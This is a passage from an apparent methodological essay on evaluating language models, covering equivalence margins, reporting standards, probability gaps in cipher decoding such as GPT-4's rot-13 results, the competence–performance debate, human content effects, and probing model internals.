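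The result depends on the margin, so the examiner has to justify the choice of margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the usual disagreement between human raters. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models had statistically significant differences between the languages but still passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The differences were at most 4.8 points, so whether the scores in the two languages count as equivalent depends on whether 10 points is a reasonable margin.

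A margin in points is also too easy to meet when scores are near the ceiling. Model B's 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so it passes with a 5-point margin even though its estimated odds ratio is 3.1. This would support the claim that Model B makes few extra mistakes on these unlikely items, but not the claim that output probability has no effect on its performance. To test for no effect, the examiner should set the margin as an odds ratio, and would need many more pairs or harder items.

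### The minimum to report

A report on a probability gap should state at least:

- **The test conditions:** the model version, prompts, temperature, reasoning setting and access to tools.
- **The sample:** the number of pairs, the number of templates or other clusters, and the number of answers per item.
- **The results for each set:** both accuracies with their intervals, and the number of pairs in each of the four outcomes.
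- **The comparison:** the gap with its paired standard error and interval, adjusted for any clusters, and the odds ratio, including whether it compares whole sets or items within pairs.
- **The item mix:** the share of likely-answer items behind any overall score.
- **The measures:** how the examiner estimated output probability, task frequency and difficulty, and the VIFs for any regression.
- **The plan:** which comparisons and equivalence margins the examiner chose before testing, and how many other comparisons were tried.
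- **The item-level results:** every answer's score, with labels that link the two items in each pair. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) provides these for all 19 models it tests, so that anyone can recalculate its figures. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not use McNemar's test, because its records did not link the results for the same item across conditions.

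## What a gap, or no gap, says about competence

GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly for 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely ones. People can accept both figures and still disagree about whether GPT-4 could decode rot-13. Some take the gap as evidence that it could not. Others think that it could, and that something else interfered on the unlikely sentences. Some linguists doubt that current models have any competence separate from their performance. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely sentences are harder for the model.

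### The case that a gap counts against the ability

Moving letters back thirteen places works the same way whatever they spell, so a model that can do it should do equally well on any message. Razeghi and colleagues applied the same logic to GPT-J. It was more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in its training data, so they questioned how far such models really reason.

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, extends the argument to language models in general. A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts performance on related tasks, and Fodor collects cases where it did not. On GSM-Symbolic, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems lowered scores by 1 to 9 points. Adding irrelevant information lowered them by up to 65 points, and by 17 for o1-preview. In another study, the early language model BERT solved nearly all the logic problems in a test when researchers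 generated them by the same method as the training problems. When they generated test problems from the same range by a different method, BERT's accuracy fell close to chance on the harder ones.

The BERT result is good evidence of a missing ability because the researchers also found the statistical shortcuts BERT had used, and the second set of problems lacked them. A gap in a benchmark score seldom comes with evidence like that.

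Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the general argument in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that ability is sufficient.
2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

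How much less confident depends on how often a model that does have the ability would show such a gap. Suppose an examiner starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has a general decoding procedure and that it has none. Suppose also that a large gap would appear in 60% of models with an imperfect procedure and 90% of models without one. After finding a gap, the examiner should calculate:

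P(procedure | gap) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

Seeing the gap then lowers confidence that the model has the procedure only from 50% to 40%. If just 5% of models with the procedure would show the gap, confidence would drop to about 5%. These figures are invented, but much of the disagreement is about whether the true share is closer to 5% or to the higher share assumed first. The earlier argument from Bayes' rule favours the higher share for any model that makes a fair number of errors, since an imperfect procedure is enough to produce a gap.

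The first step also depends on the ability being sufficient for the task. To decode "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", a model has to shift the letters and then write the odd sentence without correcting it. If leaving odd text uncorrected is a separate skill, the ability to shift letters is not sufficient for the task, and failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability. How finely to define an ability is a related difficulty, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the *specificity problem*. An examiner may define decoding so that it includes odd messages, or may define it as shifting letters only. Either is reasonable, but an examiner who chooses after seeing the results can justify calling almost any model competent or incompetent.

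In February 2025, when hardly any independent tests of reasoning models existed, Fodor also doubted that these models had solved the problem, arguing that they learn to imitate reasoning steps rather than learn the structure of a problem. GPT-5.4's scores of 97% and 99% on analogies in a scrambled alphabet are hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle altered problems, even if the model had trained on that alphabet.

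Grzankowski and colleagues reject the more sweeping objection that a system trained to predict the next token cannot be reasoning. They argue that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, and that completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. We can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model learns arithmetic from such examples. Grzankowski and colleagues also complain that people usually bring in next-token prediction after the fact, to explain away whatever a model did. This criticism does not apply to McCoy and colleagues, who used the objective to predict which items would be harder.

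### The case that something else got in the way

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They think researchers use the distinction between competence and performance to discount models' good scores but not their bad ones. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. It is one form of *anthropocentric bias*, which means judging models by human standards without justifying those standards.

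They describe three kinds of factor that can hide an ability. One is an *auxiliary task demand*, a part of the test unrelated to the ability, such as an unusual answer format. Another is a limit on computation. For example, Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering, had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

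They call the remaining kind *mechanistic interference*. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method, but its memorised answers kept interfering with it on new sums until further training removed them. A preference for likely text could interfere with decoding in a similar way. For instance, with a shift of four, GPT-4 often decoded an unlikely string correctly in its written steps but then gave a different final answer.

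However, Millière and Rathkopf's criterion makes this excuse less convincing. They count a factor as auxiliary if it comes from parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal successes. GPT-4's preference for likely text probably contributed to its successes. On likely words in rot-13, its final answers were right far more often than its steps, and a habit of turning nearly correct strings into real words would explain many of the extra correct answers. Anyone who excuses the low score on unlikely items as interference should therefore also discount the high score on likely ones.

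#### Testing the excuse

An auxiliary factor is a good explanation only if removing it improves the score. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this with 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same items in a more and a less demanding form. In the more demanding form of the grammar test, they prompted the model to say which of two sentences was more correct, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding form, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. This follows Hu and Levy (2023), who argued that string probabilities directly reflect what a model has learned about a language, while a prompt also tests whether the model understands the question.

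Models generally did better on the less demanding version of a task. The advantage was larger for smaller models in tests of grammar, word prediction and analogies, and in one 7-billion-parameter model it was also larger early in training. The Pythia models mostly did not follow this pattern. A small base model's failure to answer a prompted question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, though we can't tell from the study how much task demands affect today's much larger models.

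Hu and Frank also used trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers even when they only had to rank two options, so an easier format does not remove this preference.

Comparing string probabilities may even make matters worse for a probability gap. This method removes difficulties with instructions, but output probability affects the comparison directly. The grammar test largely avoids this problem by using pairs of nearly identical sentences, but a likely and an unlikely decoding of the same message can differ much more.

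Some proposed excuses for models' errors fail when tested. Grzankowski and colleagues compare models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, because a model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. That is plausible for counting, but GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on a spelling test, so a general inability to spell is a poor excuse for its errors with ciphers.

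### Whether current models have a separate competence

"The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical sentence that almost nobody understands at first. A reader with time and paper can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. Linguists therefore usually attribute the difficulty to working memory rather than to a gap in the reader's grammar.

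Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that current models show no meaningful distinction of this kind. They see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a model handles such sentences. They are arguing against the idea that language models are good theories of human language, so they do not discuss whether a benchmark score can underestimate a model.

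On other tasks, the amount of processing clearly matters. For example, GPT-4 did much better on shift ciphers when it could write out its steps. There is also some evidence from nested sentences. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. This shows that a model's first score on such sentences can be too low, but it doesn't fully answer Ziv and colleagues, because examples are not the same as extra time or memory.

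Ziv and colleagues also point out that people can distinguish whether a sentence is correct from how likely it is. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a mistake people are likely to make, and the sentence about the mouse is correct but unlikely. A language model's output gives only likelihoods. Ziv and colleagues consider it unclear whether models represent correctness separately, but accept that research on models' internal workings might show that they do.

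A model can decode a cipher without a separate notion of correctness, because a sentence that is very unlikely in general can still be the most probable continuation of a coded message and its instructions. For example, o1-preview decoded 47% of the least likely sentences. If Ziv and colleagues are right, examiners should stop using the word "competence" for these models and report accuracy under stated conditions, but they could keep the same matched items and statistics.

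### Claiming only that some items are harder

McCoy and colleagues can use a basic prompt because they claim that unlikely sentences are harder for GPT-4 to decode than likely ones, which they can show by testing both in the same way. If they claimed that GPT-4 cannot decode unlikely sentences at all, they would have to search for the best prompt and show that it fails even with that one.

Repeated sampling is one way to tell whether a model cannot do a task or just seldom does it. Bean and colleagues cite a study that ran its tasks many times and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail. In the cipher test, a model with a 5% chance of decoding a sentence on each try would have a more than 99% chance of decoding it at least once in 100 tries. Guessing a twenty-token nonsense sentence is practically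 impossible, so even one success would be informative, whereas one correct answer to a four-option question would mean almost nothing.

van Duijn and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the cipher result. They grant that people also overlook typos in predictable sentences, but they consider the gap between 51% and 13% much larger than they would expect from a model with a robust understanding of the task. The size of the gap is a poor basis for this, because a difference of about seven points per token would be enough to produce it. Someone might still think that too large for robust understanding, but it is a less dramatic difference to argue from.

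### People are also affected by content

If every gap showed that a model was not reasoning, much human reasoning would not count as reasoning either. People often accept the invalid argument that every student reads and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. They are much less likely to accept the equally invalid argument that every student reads and some readers are professors, so some students must be professors, although it has the same form.

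Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, the preprint of their 2024 paper, gave people and five models three kinds of logic problem:

| Problem | Effect of content on people | Effect of content on models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas" | None detected in accuracy | None detected in accuracy |
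| Judge whether a syllogism is valid | More accurate when belief and logic agree | The same, in all five models |
| Choose two of four cards to turn over to check a rule | More accurate with realistic rules | The same in three models, marginal in two |

The card problem is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7. Most people pick D, but many add the 3, which cannot disprove the rule. Participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% beat chance on realistic rules, such as one about drinking ages, but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

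Lampinen and colleagues use these results to respond to the inference from number frequencies. They say that this inference treats reasoning as purely symbolic, which human reasoning is not, and suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a gap proves the absence of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the cipher gap is like a human one. In the syllogism task, the possible answers are always "valid" and "invalid", so the effect comes from how believable the content is, not how probable the answer is as text. We don't yet know whether people with paper and enough time would also decode likely sentences more accurately.

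A closer human parallel is the Moses illusion, which Grzankowski and colleagues discuss. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle whose usual answer is that the surgeon is the patient's mother. They gave that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. We don't conclude from the Moses illusion that people have no knowledge of the Bible, so we shouldn't conclude from one such error that a model lacks competence. A high rate of such errors, after a clear warning that the question contains a change, would be much better evidence.

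#### Different errors and different standards

Comparing errors on the same items can show whether people and models solve a task differently. On the card problem, people more often chose the two cards that the rule names, while models more often included a card that didn't match the first half of the rule. But in some cases, the models' errors looked more human when Lampinen and colleagues scored answers by raw probability instead of with a PMI correction, so part of the difference came from the scoring.

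Even a real difference in method wouldn't show that the model's method is worse. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of a network that adds by an algorithm no person uses. If the algorithm works for any numbers, the network can add. They call the opposite view *mechanistic chauvinism*. The important question for a benchmark is whether the method also works on items unlike those in the test, and a probability gap is evidence about that.

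The same standard should also apply to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses *anthropofabulation*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. An examiner makes this mistake by demanding near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. An examiner who excuses people's slips needs a reason to count a model's, and one who counts people's slips should include the human score in the comparison.

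### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid these arguments by measuring what a model represents internally. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) treats answers to prompts as performance and probing as "a direct measure of competence". The study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of sentences in 17 languages, such as "A toaster is used for heating food" and the same sentence about a coffee maker.

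The probe's results correlated strongly with the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. From this, He and colleagues conclude that these probabilities closely track the model's internal representations. But the probe may have picked up only the word associations that made one sentence more probable than the other. The model did best when the wrong sentence was about something quite unrelated, such as a wren, which either word associations or knowledge of kitchens could explain. They also used the probe's result from whichever layer did best, which gives the probe an advantage over the other two measures.

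Van Duijn and colleagues give two general reasons for caution. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and a model may contain information it never uses. For example, a probe might find every correct letter of a coded message in the activations of a model that always writes the wrong sentence. This would show that the activations contained the information, but not that the model could use it to decode the message.

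The usual way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Researchers did this with Othello-GPT, a small model they trained to predict legal moves in Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it must have been using the representation. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves, but a later study got the same result with simple linear probes.

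A similar experiment could test what causes a probability gap in an open model. The examiner would look for internal representations of the decoded letters and check whether they are equally accurate for likely and unlikely sentences. If they are, and strengthening them turns wrong answers into right ones, the model had decoded the letters and then overridden them. If the representations are less accurate for unlikely sentences, the decoding itself depends on probability. These experiments require access to the model's weights, and van Duijn and colleagues note that most have used small models and narrow tasks. For a closed model, an examiner usually must rely on the model's written steps and patterns of error.

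### Four patterns of results

Suppose an examiner has tested a model on matched likely and unlikely items. In this table, "high" means close to the maximum.

| Scores | What they support | What else could explain them | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, no gap | The model has a procedure that is reliable on items like these | The items are too easy to reveal a gap, or the model trained on them | Harder matched items written after the model's release |
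| High, with a gap | It has a working procedure, but probability influences its errors | Correcting answers towards likely text raises the score on likely items | Grade the steps separately, and include items where one word has become implausible |
| Low, with a gap | It relies on likely text, either alone or to support a weak procedure | The format or a lack of computation causes most of the errors | Read the errors, then add worked examples and room for written steps |
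| Low, no gap | It cannot do the task reliably under these conditions | Scores are too close to zero or to chance for a gap to appear | Easier items and a measure that gives partial credit |

High scores with no gap are the best result for a model, but they need a second test on harder items, because o1-preview's gap in sorting words appeared only on harder lists. If those lists had also shown no gap, with an interval narrow enough to pass an equivalence test, the case that o1-preview sorts words by a general procedure would have been much stronger.

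If a model scores higher on likely items but still gets most unlikely ones right, it makes little sense to deny the ability altogether. It is unclear, though, how much of the model's success on likely items depends on their being likely. The score on unlikely items is a more cautious estimate of how reliable the procedure is, but it may be too low if the model works out the right answer and then replaces it with a more likely one.

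Low scores with a gap are the hardest to interpret, because a model that executes a procedure badly can have the same accuracies as one that lacks the procedure. The errors are more informative than the accuracies. For example, GPT-4 produced near-misses on rot-13 but a line from Hamlet on a rare shift.

Low scores without a gap can also mean different things. We can't tell from scores of zero on both sets, like Gemini 1.0's on the coded sentences, whether probability affects the model's answers. But if a model scored 40% on both sets in a task where guessing earns nothing, it must have some way of finding the answers, and its errors apparently have little to do with how likely those answers are. It might, for example, lose its place in long messages, which the examiner could check by testing whether accuracy falls with length.

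### What a benchmark's author may claim

Bean and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark define what they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and measure separate skills separately. Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model's errors correlate with a property the benchmark is not supposed to measure. Output probability, task frequency, and the option prior in a multiple-choice test are such properties.

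Such a check might change a claim based on GSM8K scores. The benchmark's makers say its problems are hard because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest finding out how much each skill contributes. If accuracy also depended on how common the numbers in the problems were, that would be another contribution to report and a further reason not to describe the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

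For the cipher test, these claims run from the easiest to support to the hardest:

1. **"With this prompt, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones."** The results are enough.
2. **"Unlikely sentences are harder for GPT-4 to decode."** This requires matched items, an interval for the gap, and checks on other causes such as length and grammar.
3. **"GPT-4 can apply rot-13, but less reliably when the answer is unlikely."** This also requires evidence that it applies the cipher to both kinds of sentence, such as correct written steps or errors confined to a word or two.
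4. **"GPT-4 can decode shift ciphers."** This requires good results on many shifts. GPT-4's accuracy of 2% with a shift of two rules the claim out for direct answers.
5. **"GPT-4 is good at logical reasoning."** No cipher test could support this alone. The author would have to show that scores on the test predict scores on quite different reasoning tasks, and that they do so better than a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text.

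Negative claims need as much care. The results support the claim that GPT-4 failed to decode most of these sentences when it had to answer directly, but not the claim that it cannot decode rot-13, because it decoded half of the likely sentences and some of the unlikely ones.
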